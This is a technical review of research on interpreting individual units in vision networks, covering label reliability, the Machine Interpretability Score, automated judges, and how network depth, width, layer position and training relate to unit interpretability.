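A program that compares thousands of candidate labels on one probing dataset may choose a label that fits those images partly by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large this effect can be. They point out that labelling a unit is like training a classifier in reverse, because it looks for a concept that matches a given unit instead of a network that matches a given concept. In both cases, the best fit on a limited sample may be worse on new data, so the machine learning theory that bounds this error also applies to labels.

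Suppose a program scores each of *K* candidate labels on *n* relevant images. With probability 1 − δ, every score is within

*r* = √(ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*n*))

of the value it would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. In the worst case, the program overrates the label it chooses by *r* and underrates the best one by *r*, so its choice is at most 2*r* worse than the best label on the list.

The formula includes *K* because each additional candidate gives a wrong label another chance to fit by coincidence. The effect is small because *K* enters only through its logarithm. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, going from Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words raises *r* from 0.010 to 0.012 if the score is accuracy.

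Rare concepts have a much larger effect because they reduce *n*. Accuracy uses every image, but the hit rate uses only those that show the concept. The table applies Yan and colleagues' formulas to 50,000 images, 20,000 candidate labels and a unit that is active on 5% of the images.

| Measure | Images that count | *r* for a concept in 1 of 10 images | *r* for a concept in 1 of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
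| Accuracy | all | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| IoU | those that activate the unit or show the concept | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hit rate | those that show the concept | 0.04 | 0.37 |

For the rare concept, the hit rate could be off by 0.37 in either direction, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. INVERT's measure has the same problem. Accuracy failed both the missing-labels and the extra-labels test. It looks best in the table because it hardly depends on the concept, which makes it easy to estimate precisely. IoU passed both tests and remains fairly precise for rare concepts, so it is the best of the three. There is no such formula for correlation, but in simulations its error also shrank with the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images.

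Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case limits. The formula treats all candidates as unrelated, although "dog" and "puppy" will usually be right or wrong together.

### A set of possible labels

Yan and colleagues also directly measure how much a label depends on the particular images used. They use the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing images at random from the original dataset and putting each image back before the next draw. Each new dataset is as large as the original but contains some images several times and others not at all. They run the labelling program on 100 of these datasets and count how often it gives each label.

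Suppose it answers "python" 70 times, "reptile" 20 times, "snake" 8 times and "rope" twice. The method adds labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. The set here is "python", "reptile" and "snake". A reader can see that the unit has something to do with snakes and that "python" is uncertain, which a single label would have hidden.

The networks have to process each image only once, which keeps down the computing time for the extra runs. For CLIP-Dissect, these runs add about 30% to the total time with Broden's concepts and more than double it with 20,000 words.

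Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three networks, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. The table shows, averaged over units, how often each program gave a unit its most frequent label and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: most frequent label | Network Dissection: labels needed |
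|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect departed from its usual label in a third of the runs, even though all the images came from the same collection. Some of these changes are harmless, such as a switch from "reptile" to "snake", but they count as much as a switch from "reptile" to "signage". Network Dissection was more stable on two of the networks, possibly because it also uses the position of the active region in the image. On ConvNeXt, it was less stable than CLIP-Dissect.

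A label can be stable across runs and still be wrong. Network Dissection's most frequent label for a ViT-B/16 unit came up in 91% of the runs, but *Beyond Top Activations*, in its automatic comparison, reports an average correlation of only 0.03 between the program's labels for that network and the activations. The two studies adapted the program to the transformer in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a program that chooses from a limited list of concepts can easily return the same poor match every time.

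Smaller datasets make labels less reliable. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with between 100 and 50,000 ImageNet images, one unit's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's among "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". They judged from a few examples that the labels from larger datasets described the units better.

They also prove that the set of labels probably contains the right one if that label is on the program's list and fits the unit better than every other label by a clear margin. Near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" violate the second condition, and a polysemantic unit may have no single right label. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so a peculiarity of the original dataset can affect every run.

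For the same reason, neither the error bound nor the bootstrap can predict what happens with a different kind of image. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray classifier with a unit that supposedly detects lung opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia, but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the cloudy X-rays in the probing dataset all come from that hospital, "lung opacity" will fit the unit in every bootstrap run. A researcher would discover the mistake only by adding X-rays from other hospitals.

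## Can software predict which units people will understand?

A program can take the two-choice test in place of people. In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues built one that solves each trial by comparing how similar the images look. Its scores agree with human scores almost as closely as the noise in the human scores allows. On average, scoring all the units of a network takes less than an hour on a graphics card.

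With their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues published more than 130,000 human answers, each with a confidence rating and a reaction time, so that others could look for patterns. They also tested two simpler predictors themselves. A unit might be easier to understand if its activation map has one sharp peak, which singles out a part of the image, or if it responds to only a few images. Neither property was meaningfully related to the human scores. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) proposed another automated measure. Klindt helped develop both that measure and, with two co-authors, the 2024 program.

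### How the program takes the test

The 2024 program uses activations only to rank ImageNet's training images. For each unit, it takes the 200 images with the highest mean activation and the 200 with the lowest, and builds 20 trials from them. At each end of the ranking, the 180 most extreme images are references, nine per trial, and the other 20 are queries. The program skips units whose activation is practically the same for every image.

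It then solves each trial as follows:

1. It measures the similarity of each query to each reference with DreamSim, which converts an image into a list of numbers using several vision networks and takes the cosine between two lists. The developers of DreamSim tuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike.
2. For each query, it averages the similarities to the nine strongly activating references and, separately, to the nine weakly activating ones.
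3. It subtracts the second average from the first. The result is Δ₊ for the strong query and Δ₋ for the weak one.
4. It computes *D* = Δ₊ − Δ₋, which is positive if the strong query fits the strong references better than the weak query does.
5. It turns *D* into a probability of answering correctly, using the sigmoid function: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*/0.16)).

The average of *p* over the 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

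In the earlier example of a unit that responds to stripes, the strong query was a crosswalk and the weak one a bowl of soup. With made-up similarities, the trial could look like this:

| | Crosswalk | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the strong references | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Average similarity to the weak references | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Difference | Δ₊ = 0.20 | Δ₋ = −0.08 |

Here *D* is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28, and 0.28 / 0.16 = 1.75, so *p* = 0.85.

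The paper multiplies *D* by a constant α = 0.16. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so *D* cannot exceed 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66. Since the paper reports scores of 0.99, the program presumably divides by 0.16, as in this example.

The constant sets how confident the program's answer is for a given difference. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it so that the program's scores covered roughly the same range as the human ones, using a random 5% (about 38) of the units that people had judged. It is the only number they fitted to the human answers. Changing it shifts the level of the scores much more than their order, so the fitting can't explain why the program ranks units much as people do.

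The MIS is an average probability rather than the share of trials answered correctly. If *D* were 0.05 in all 20 trials, the program would choose the right image every time, but the unit would score only 0.58.

### Agreement with human scores and the noise ceiling

Across individual units, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with the human interpretability score. Even a perfect program could not reach 1, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers and would change if other people took the test. The highest correlation this noise allows is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, Zimmermann and colleagues treated each unit's measured score as its true chance of a correct answer, simulated 30 new answers per unit, and repeated this 1,000 times. This gave a ceiling of 0.82.

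If that estimate is right, the program's correlation with human scores free of this noise would be about 0.80 / 0.82 = 0.98. Researchers would also need more human answers per unit to tell whether a new program is better.

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal for single units but not for the averages of whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the calculation with two older measures, which compare images using networks trained on ImageNet:

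| Similarity measure | Networks behind it | Correlation across units | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | AlexNet | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | VGG-16 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | several newer networks | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The correlation of 0.98 across networks is weak evidence that software can predict how well people will understand a single unit. Errors for individual units largely cancel out in an average, so even LPIPS orders the networks almost perfectly. The human data cover nine networks but 14 conditions, because two of the networks have several versions of the test. If the comparison includes the versions with harder queries, the correlation is also inflated, because part of it comes from detecting that those queries are harder.

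Zimmermann and colleagues show eight units for which the program's score differed clearly from the human score. The program's score was higher for four of them and lower for the other four. Five of the eight are from the third block of DenseNet-201, but the examples are too few to establish that the program does worse on dense networks. Some of the human scores may also be inaccurate, since each unit received only 30 answers.

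### A prediction made in advance

The correlations so far concern units that people had already judged. For a stricter test, the researchers scored all the other units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 workers on Mechanical Turk took the two-choice test on these 168 units.

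People did significantly better on the units the program predicted would be easiest than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly worse on those it predicted would be hardest. Their scores were also close to the predicted values. This is strong evidence that the predictions work, because the most extreme of thousands of predictions are especially likely to be mistakes. If a low MIS had often been a fluke, people would have scored near the network's average on many of the "hardest" units.

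On the new units, the correlation between MIS and human score was 0.85. It could exceed the earlier ceiling of 0.82 because the new sample was made up of extremes, so the true scores were more spread out and the same amount of noise lowered the correlation less. For the same reason, the 0.85 doesn't mean that the program can put two average units in the right order. No one has tested whether a unit with an MIS of 0.90 is clearer than one with 0.85, and 30 answers per unit would be too few to find out.

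### What the score leaves out

A unit's MIS depends on the kind of example image used. All the scores above use photographs. With synthetic images as references and the same settings, the program's averages across networks again tracked the human averages (a correlation of 0.95), but both were much lower. A unit can therefore be easy to predict from photographs but hard from synthetic images. The usual score also covers only the extremes of a unit's range, because its 200 images are less than 0.02% of ImageNet's training set. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated another version with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

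A high score doesn't identify what a unit responds to. With the feather detector described earlier, the program can find the right answer by matching one bird to other birds, without separating feathers from beaks or sky. The pattern a unit responds to may also be trivial. Before any training, the units of a ResNet-50 depended heavily on colour, yet their average MIS was above 0.5.

DreamSim compares whole images and has no information about where the unit was active, which probably lowers the score of some units that people understand. For example, the top images of a lamp detector might show a bedroom, a restaurant and a street at night. A person can spot the lamp in each, but the whole images are not very similar.

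The program may also share the human test's elimination shortcut. Rearranging the formula for *D* shows how. In the stripes example,

*D* = (0.45 − 0.22) + (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.23 + 0.05

The first bracket compares the two queries with the strong references, and the second compares them with the weak ones. If the strong references were irrelevant to the unit, the first bracket would be about zero, but the second would still be 0.05, giving a *p* of 0.58. This is an inference from the formula, because Colin and colleagues ran their control experiment only with people. A high correlation with human scores can't show whether the program's score relies on the shortcut, because the human scores contain it too. Running the program with references from the middle of each unit's ranking would measure the effect directly and take very little computation.

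### Other automatic judges since 2025

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the idea to features from a language model, so their program compares passages of text instead of images. They also designed an intruder test, in which the judge sees five passages and must find the one that doesn't activate the feature. Random guessing would score 20%. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and averaged 65%.

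The similarity program's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model that took the intruder test. The comparison favours the language model because it did the same task as the people. But Paulo and Belrose also blame the similarity program's small size and the fact that it compares whole passages instead of the words on which the feature is active. The second weakness would also affect DreamSim with the lamps. Zimmermann and colleagues had already suggested using a model that handles both images and text as the judge, partly because it could also describe the unit in words.

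*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* does something similar for sparse-autoencoder features of images. Its program divides each image into a grid, and a captioning model describes every cell. A language model reads the captions and activations for five top images and writes an explanation. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the activations in five other top images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Unlike the MIS, this method produces a description, but a poor caption or explanation can lower the score of a clear feature. The method also tests explanations on a mixture of top and random images, and such samples often fail to expose explanations that are too general.

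The paper compared this score with six standard measures, such as how few features are active at once and how similar a feature's top images are to one another. The new score did not correlate with the standard measures, and the standard measures did not correlate with one another. The MIS was not among the six, but the result is still a reason for caution about any single number, because another team had validated one of the six, the Monosemanticity Score, in an experiment with people.

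### Can a network be trained for clearer units?

Once a program can score units quickly, a researcher could in principle train a network to raise the score. The current MIS isn't suited to this. Training depends on how a small change in the weights would change the score, but activations affect the MIS only through the ranking of images. A small change usually leaves the ranking, and so the score, unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore called for an approximation that responds smoothly to the weights.

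They also warned that optimizing the score could produce networks that score well but remain hard to understand. For example, a network could add units that respond to plain blue or plain green pictures. These units would be very predictable but explain little about the network's decisions. A network could also learn to make each unit's 200 top images look alike without making the unit's responses to the rest of the dataset any clearer.

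Published training experiments have used other measures. Shen et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, fine-tuned networks to maximize a different interpretability score and report that classification also improved. Their score measures a network's whole representation, so the result doesn't show that single units became easier for people to predict.

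Ordinary training choices can also affect how clear units are. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares a VGG-13 trained with and without dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. With dropout, most units were clearer and more specific to one category. One unit in the network without dropout responded to both feathers and sunsets, while its closest counterpart in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

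A training penalty can organize units without making each one easier to understand. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tests a penalty that encourages related neurons to form clusters. The clusters influenced the network's predictions more than random groups of neurons did, but single neurons were no more selective for particular categories than before.

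Training networks to judge similarity as people do might also make their units easier to understand, but the kind of similarity seems to matter. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared six vision transformers. They found no significant relation between how well people could locate a network's features and how closely the network matched fine-grained human judgements, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third. The correlation was −0.41 (*p* = 0.42) on NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim. For broad judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, the correlation was 0.84 (*p* = 0.04) on one dataset and 0.71 (*p* = 0.11) on another. They conclude that further gains in interpretability depend more on whether a network groups things by meaning as people do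 than on whether it matches their fine-grained judgements. This doesn't count against using DreamSim to judge similarity, since a measure can recognize similar images without having clear units of its own.

The strongest predictor in the six-network comparison was how concentrated a feature's activation was within the image, with a correlation of 0.91. The 2023 study had found no such relation for single units. Both results may be right, because the first compares network averages and the second compares individual units. The correlation might arise because a concentrated feature gives people an obvious place to click, but concentrated features also received more plausible written descriptions, so the clicking task can't be the whole explanation. Since the correlation is based on only six networks, a training experiment that changes only concentration would be more convincing.

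## Are units easier to interpret in deeper or wider networks?

Deeper convolutional networks match more named concepts in their last layer, but people are no better at predicting how the networks' units respond. "Deeper" and "wider" can compare a deep network with a shallow one, late layers with early layers of the same network, or wide layers with narrow ones. A result about one comparison doesn't establish the others. If later layers are easier to interpret, for instance, it doesn't follow that adding layers makes a network easier to interpret.

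### Deep and shallow networks: counting named concepts

Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare five architectures by their number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches. They examined only the last convolutional layer of each network, where most object and scene detectors appear. The table ranks the architectures by this count and gives each network's depth and the width of that layer.

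| Rank by unique detectors | Network | Depth | Width of last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 |
| 2 | DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 |
| 3 | VGG-16 | 16 | 512 |
| 4 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 |
| 5 | AlexNet | 8 | 256 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. But the widest layer they compared has almost nine times as many units as the narrowest, and each extra unit is another chance to match a new concept. The five networks are in the same order by depth as by width, so their interpretability ranking can't show which of the two matters. The ranking also doesn't fully follow that order, since ResNet-152 ranks above DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 above GoogLeNet, even though the lower-ranked network in each pair is both deeper and wider.

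Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units is an obvious correction, and it puts VGG first. Zhou and colleagues kept the plain count as their main measure because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, though they acknowledged that it might favour large networks.

Dividing has the opposite bias, because a second lamp detector adds a unit but no new concept. Suppose that half the units in every layer match a concept, and that each of these matches one of *K* = 150 equally common concepts at random. A layer with *n* units is then expected to cover

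*K* · (1 − (1 − 0.5/*K*)ⁿ)

different concepts. The units are equally clear in every row of the following table:

| Units in the layer | Units that match a concept | Different concepts | Different concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 86 | 34% |
| 512 | 256 | 123 | 24% |
| 768 | 384 | 138 | 18% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 150 | 7% |

The widest layer looks best by count and the narrowest by ratio. The share of units that match any concept would be a fairer measure of how clear the units are, and it is 50% in every row.

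If VGG's units were no easier to interpret than AlexNet's, its 512-unit layer should have a lower ratio than AlexNet's 256-unit layer, but it had a higher one. This is the best evidence in the comparison that depth makes units easier to interpret, although it rests on one pair of networks that also differ in their filters.

The networks also differ in batch normalization, which ResNet and DenseNet use but the original AlexNet and VGG don't. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly (from 50.0% to 50.5%) but the number of detectors fell considerably. ResNet and DenseNet may therefore have ranked higher despite their normalization layers.

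### Deep and shallow networks: predicting activations

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave people the two-choice test on units from nine networks, chosen to vary one aspect of design at a time as far as possible:

- GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 differ in depth and width.
- ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, has 89 million weights, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million.
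- ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer.
- Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B/32 learned from 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.
- Robust ResNet-50 was trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to images.

There was good reason to expect units in larger networks to be easier to interpret. If superposition makes units polysemantic, a network with more units should mix fewer features in each one.

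With photographs as references, all nine networks scored about 80%. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of them. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did worse. The networks whose classifications most resemble people's did not have clearer units either.

With synthetic images, Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still much more helpful than synthetic images for all the networks tested with both, so robust training mainly improves the synthetic images.

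A sample of 84 units per network rules out a large benefit from depth or width, but it could have missed a gain of three or four points. Answering by elimination may also have inflated some networks' scores more than others.

### The 835-network survey

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) to score the units of 835 networks, excluding the first and last layers. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Scoring every unit in the remaining layers removes the sampling error of the 2023 study, but the scores are a program's estimates of how people would respond.

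The survey's ranking of the networks from the human study does not suggest that greater depth or width makes units easier to interpret. GoogLeNet ranked first, ahead of ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, in that order. When the program used queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles instead of the extremes, GoogLeNet still ranked first, but the order of the other three was reversed. Their order evidently depends on how much of a unit's range the test covers.

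The survey could test the effect of depth much more cleanly than the published comparisons do, because it includes ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, each trained with the same three recipes. However, Zimmermann and colleagues don't plot these networks' scores against depth.

One result can be worked out from their list of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and MIS. Some of its entries are:

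| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which mixes convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Since ResNet-34 is on the list, every more accurate network in the survey must have a lower MIS. These networks include the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers trained with the same recipe, so going beyond 34 layers did not raise the average score in this family. The differences may be tiny, as ResNet-50 with group normalization scores only 0.003 lower.

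### Are more accurate networks harder to interpret?

Across the 835 networks, the average MIS has a correlation of about −0.5 with ImageNet accuracy, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the scores. The table above suggests that accuracy can increase with little loss in MIS, at least up to a point. From GoogLeNet to the ResNet-50 with group normalization, accuracy rises by 12 points while the MIS drops by less than 0.01.

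The correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units less clear, because the more accurate networks tend to be newer, and many are transformers or had extra training data. A network's average score also depends partly on its mix of layers, which differs between networks. On average, the program gave linear layers the highest scores, followed by convolutions, batch normalization and layer normalization (the kind most transformers use).

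In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and human scores for photographs, but a moderate relation would have been hard to detect with nine networks whose scores were all close to 80%. In 2026, Colin and colleagues reported that interpretability was unrelated to performance on any of their benchmarks. They tested only six networks, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. All six are vision transformers, so the results don't show how depth affects interpretability in ResNet or DenseNet.

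Network Dissection suggests the opposite. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers for three other photo collections on activations from each network's last convolutional layer, and found that networks with more unique object detectors gave higher accuracy. But in their plots, networks trained on labelled images cluster apart from those trained without labels, and have both more detectors and higher accuracy. That difference between the groups would produce a positive correlation even if detector count and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

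### Why do the studies disagree?

GoogLeNet ranks fourth of five in Network Dissection and first of 835 in the survey. Network Dissection counts concepts that a layer covers, while the two-choice test and the MIS measure how predictable an average unit is. Two invented layers show how the measures can come apart:

| | Units | Different concepts matched | Average two-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
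| Layer A | 256 | 40 | 95% |
| Layer B | 2,048 | 300 | 80% |

Layer B has far more unique detectors, but layer A is better for predicting what a randomly chosen unit will do.

A unit can also affect the concept total and the average score differently. Ten units that all respond to plain blue add one concept to the total but ten high scores to the average. A unit that responds to the corner of a room adds no concept, because Broden has no such label, but people could still predict its activations well. Conversely, a unit might overlap well with the pixels labelled "wheel" and still have top photographs so varied that DreamSim gives them low similarity scores.

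The studies also used different layers and training data. Network Dissection's ranking covers one late layer, and Zhou and colleagues used networks trained on Places as well as ImageNet. The survey averages over nearly all layers of networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both results could be right if a deep network's last layer is highly interpretable but many of its middle layers are much less so.

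### New measures on convolutional networks in 2025

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores units in the next-to-last layer on clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. For each unit, a vision network converts the top-activating images into embeddings. Clarity is the average similarity between these embeddings, polysemanticity is higher when they fall into separate groups, and redundancy is higher when different units have similar top-activating images. The measures agreed fairly well with crowd workers' judgements, with correlations above 0.74.

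Among common networks trained on ImageNet, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had units that were harder to interpret. Units in the narrow ResNet-18 were more polysemantic, which fits the idea that a layer with too few units has to mix features. Units in the larger ResNet-101 were more redundant. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers.

This partly contradicts the survey, where the small GoogLeNet came first. The two studies again cover different layers, and clarity doesn't account for the weakly activating images that the two-choice test also includes.

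The pretrained networks differ in many ways besides size, so a separate experiment in the paper is more useful for judging depth. It compares several networks trained from scratch on the same 26 ImageNet categories for 100 epochs (full passes through the training images). The figures are percentages for networks trained without dropout.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
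| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.5 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 89.6 | 88.9 |

ResNet-50 is slightly clearer than ResNet-34, but the difference of 2.1 points is small compared with the changes within one training run. In a longer run, ResNet-50's clarity varied between 43.5 and 51.2 across checkpoints. ResNet-50's last layer is also four times as wide as ResNet-34's, so even a reliable difference could come from width rather than depth.

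Batch normalization had a larger effect, lowering VGG-13's clarity by about 6 points. This is in line with what Zhou and colleagues saw in AlexNet using a different measure.

In these experiments, how a network was trained affected its last layer more than whether it had 34 or 50 layers. Adding a penalty on the layer's total activation raised ResNet-34's clarity from 45.0 to 60.2 and lowered its redundancy from 84.4 to 44.8. Training ResNet-50 only to tell animals from objects, rather than to name all 26 categories, reduced its clarity from 44.3 to 29.8.

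### Early and late layers of the same network

Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in later layers in every architecture whose layers they compared. In AlexNet, raters had also accepted descriptions for a larger share of units in the last layer than in the first.

The 835-network survey found a less regular pattern. Average scores are high in the earliest layers, drop over the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. The high early scores are plausible because early units often respond to simple colours and edges.

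Zimmermann and colleagues summarize the trend with a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's position and its score, for convolutional and linear layers together. They calculated it after sorting the layers by position into 30 groups of equal size (bins) and averaging each group. Across single layers, the correlation is only 0.38. The table shows how much averaging changes the correlation for position and for relative width, which is a layer's width compared with that of other layers of the same type in its network.

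| Property of the layer | Type of layer | Correlation of bin averages | Correlation of single layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Position | batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Relative width | convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Relative width | batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Averaging within bins removes most of the differences between layers that are unrelated to position or width. For example, suppose five bins have true averages of 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, and single layers scatter around these with a standard deviation of 0.055. The correlation across single layers is 0.25. With thousands of layers in each bin, the scatter cancels out and the correlation of the five averages is almost 1.

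The bin averages show a trend, but the correlation of 0.38 means that a layer's position accounts for only about 14% of the variation between layers. Position is therefore a poor guide to which layer of a given network will be easy to understand.

For most of the nine networks they tested in 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial correlation between a unit's position in the network and its human interpretability score, though their sample was probably too small to reveal a weak trend. The correlation was strong in CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32, but much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones.

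### Are late units more polysemantic?

Late units may be easier to predict and still respond to more unrelated things. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, compared the last two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them into CLIP embeddings and divided them into two to five clusters. They then scored

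- how well the clusters separate,
- how closely the clusters follow the images' category labels, and
- how much better each cluster's best text label fits than its second-best.

Each of the three scores is compared with the same score on randomized data and converted to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The polysemanticity index is the product of these three numbers. A unit at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125, and a unit with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an index of 0.50.

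Units in the last stage had clearly higher polysemanticity values, with a median above the 75th percentile of the previous stage. The last stage is also twice as wide at its output, so the wider layer was more polysemantic in this comparison, contrary to what superposition would suggest.

The index may measure more than polysemanticity. Late units are closer to the classifier's output, so their patches may follow category labels more closely even if the unit has one theme. For example, the patches for a unit that responds to all dogs could split neatly by breed.

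The randomized data for the first score are also questionable. Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all the embeddings together, which leaves the distances between patches unchanged. The rotated patches should therefore cluster as well as the originals, yet the paper reports that this score separates real units from randomized ones perfectly, which is hard to explain.

An experiment on ten high-scoring units also gave an odd result. Gupta and Kumar replaced each unit's most activating patch with another patch. The activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the unit's other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real, but if a unit responds strongly to both clusters, a patch from either should activate it. The rest of the photograph stayed the same and may have affected the activation.

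Even if late units are more polysemantic, they can score high in the two-choice test, because a second clear meaning makes a unit harder to name but not necessarily harder to predict. One unit in the last stage responds to upright, column-like structures and to foliage. Suppose five of its nine reference images show columns and four show leaves. A participant who sees a column in one query and a bowl of soup in the other will choose correctly without having to find one theme that fits all nine images.

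### Wide and narrow layers

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of width by widening AlexNet. They removed the fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, averaged each unit's activation map, and connected the 768 averages to the class scores. They trained this network on Places365. In another version, they also tripled the width of the other convolutional layers, except the first.

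Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard AlexNet's, but the wider last layer had many more unique detectors. In the version with several widened layers, those layers also had more unique detectors. Widening the last layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added hardly any new concepts.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or because more concepts do not help it recognize scenes. A limited list of concepts would also produce a plateau. In the earlier calculation with 150 concepts, going from 256 to 768 units adds 52 concepts and going from 768 to 2,048 adds only 12, although the units are equally clear at all three sizes.

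The experiment shows that a wider layer covers more concepts, up to a limit, but not whether its average unit is easier to interpret. The widened networks also lack the standard AlexNet's fully connected layers, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of width. A network with the original 256 units and the same final layers as the widened networks would have separated the two changes.

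In the 2024 survey, wider convolutional and linear layers had higher average scores. The best, middle and worst units all scored higher in wide layers, so a few outstanding units can't explain the trend. However, the trend is weak, since relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation between individual convolutional and linear layers, and almost none between batch normalization layers.

Width is also confounded with a layer's position in the network. VGG and ResNet widen their layers towards the end, so a trend with width could be due to position, or the reverse. Zimmermann and colleagues mention this but don't correct for it.

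Some architectures make it possible to separate the effects of a layer's depth and width. DenseNet-201's 3 × 3 convolutions all have 32 channels, so width can't explain any change in their scores from early to late layers. In each bottleneck block of ResNet-50, the last convolution has four times as many channels as the two before it and lies at almost the same depth. Comparing them would test width with depth nearly fixed, though the layers also have different roles in the block.

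Zimmermann and colleagues take their result as a hint that widening layers, instead of adding more of them, could make a network more interpretable. Relative width can't support that advice, because doubling the width of every layer leaves each layer's relative width unchanged. In the direct comparison available, the narrower ResNet-50 is more interpretable than Wide ResNet-50 with the usual queries but less interpretable with the harder ones.

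A wider layer also gives researchers more units to examine. The additional units provide little new information if they mostly repeat concepts that other units already detect, as the high redundancy of ResNet-101 suggests.

### How units change during training

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored its units after each one. The average MIS jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving. Nearly all of the initial jump came from later layers.

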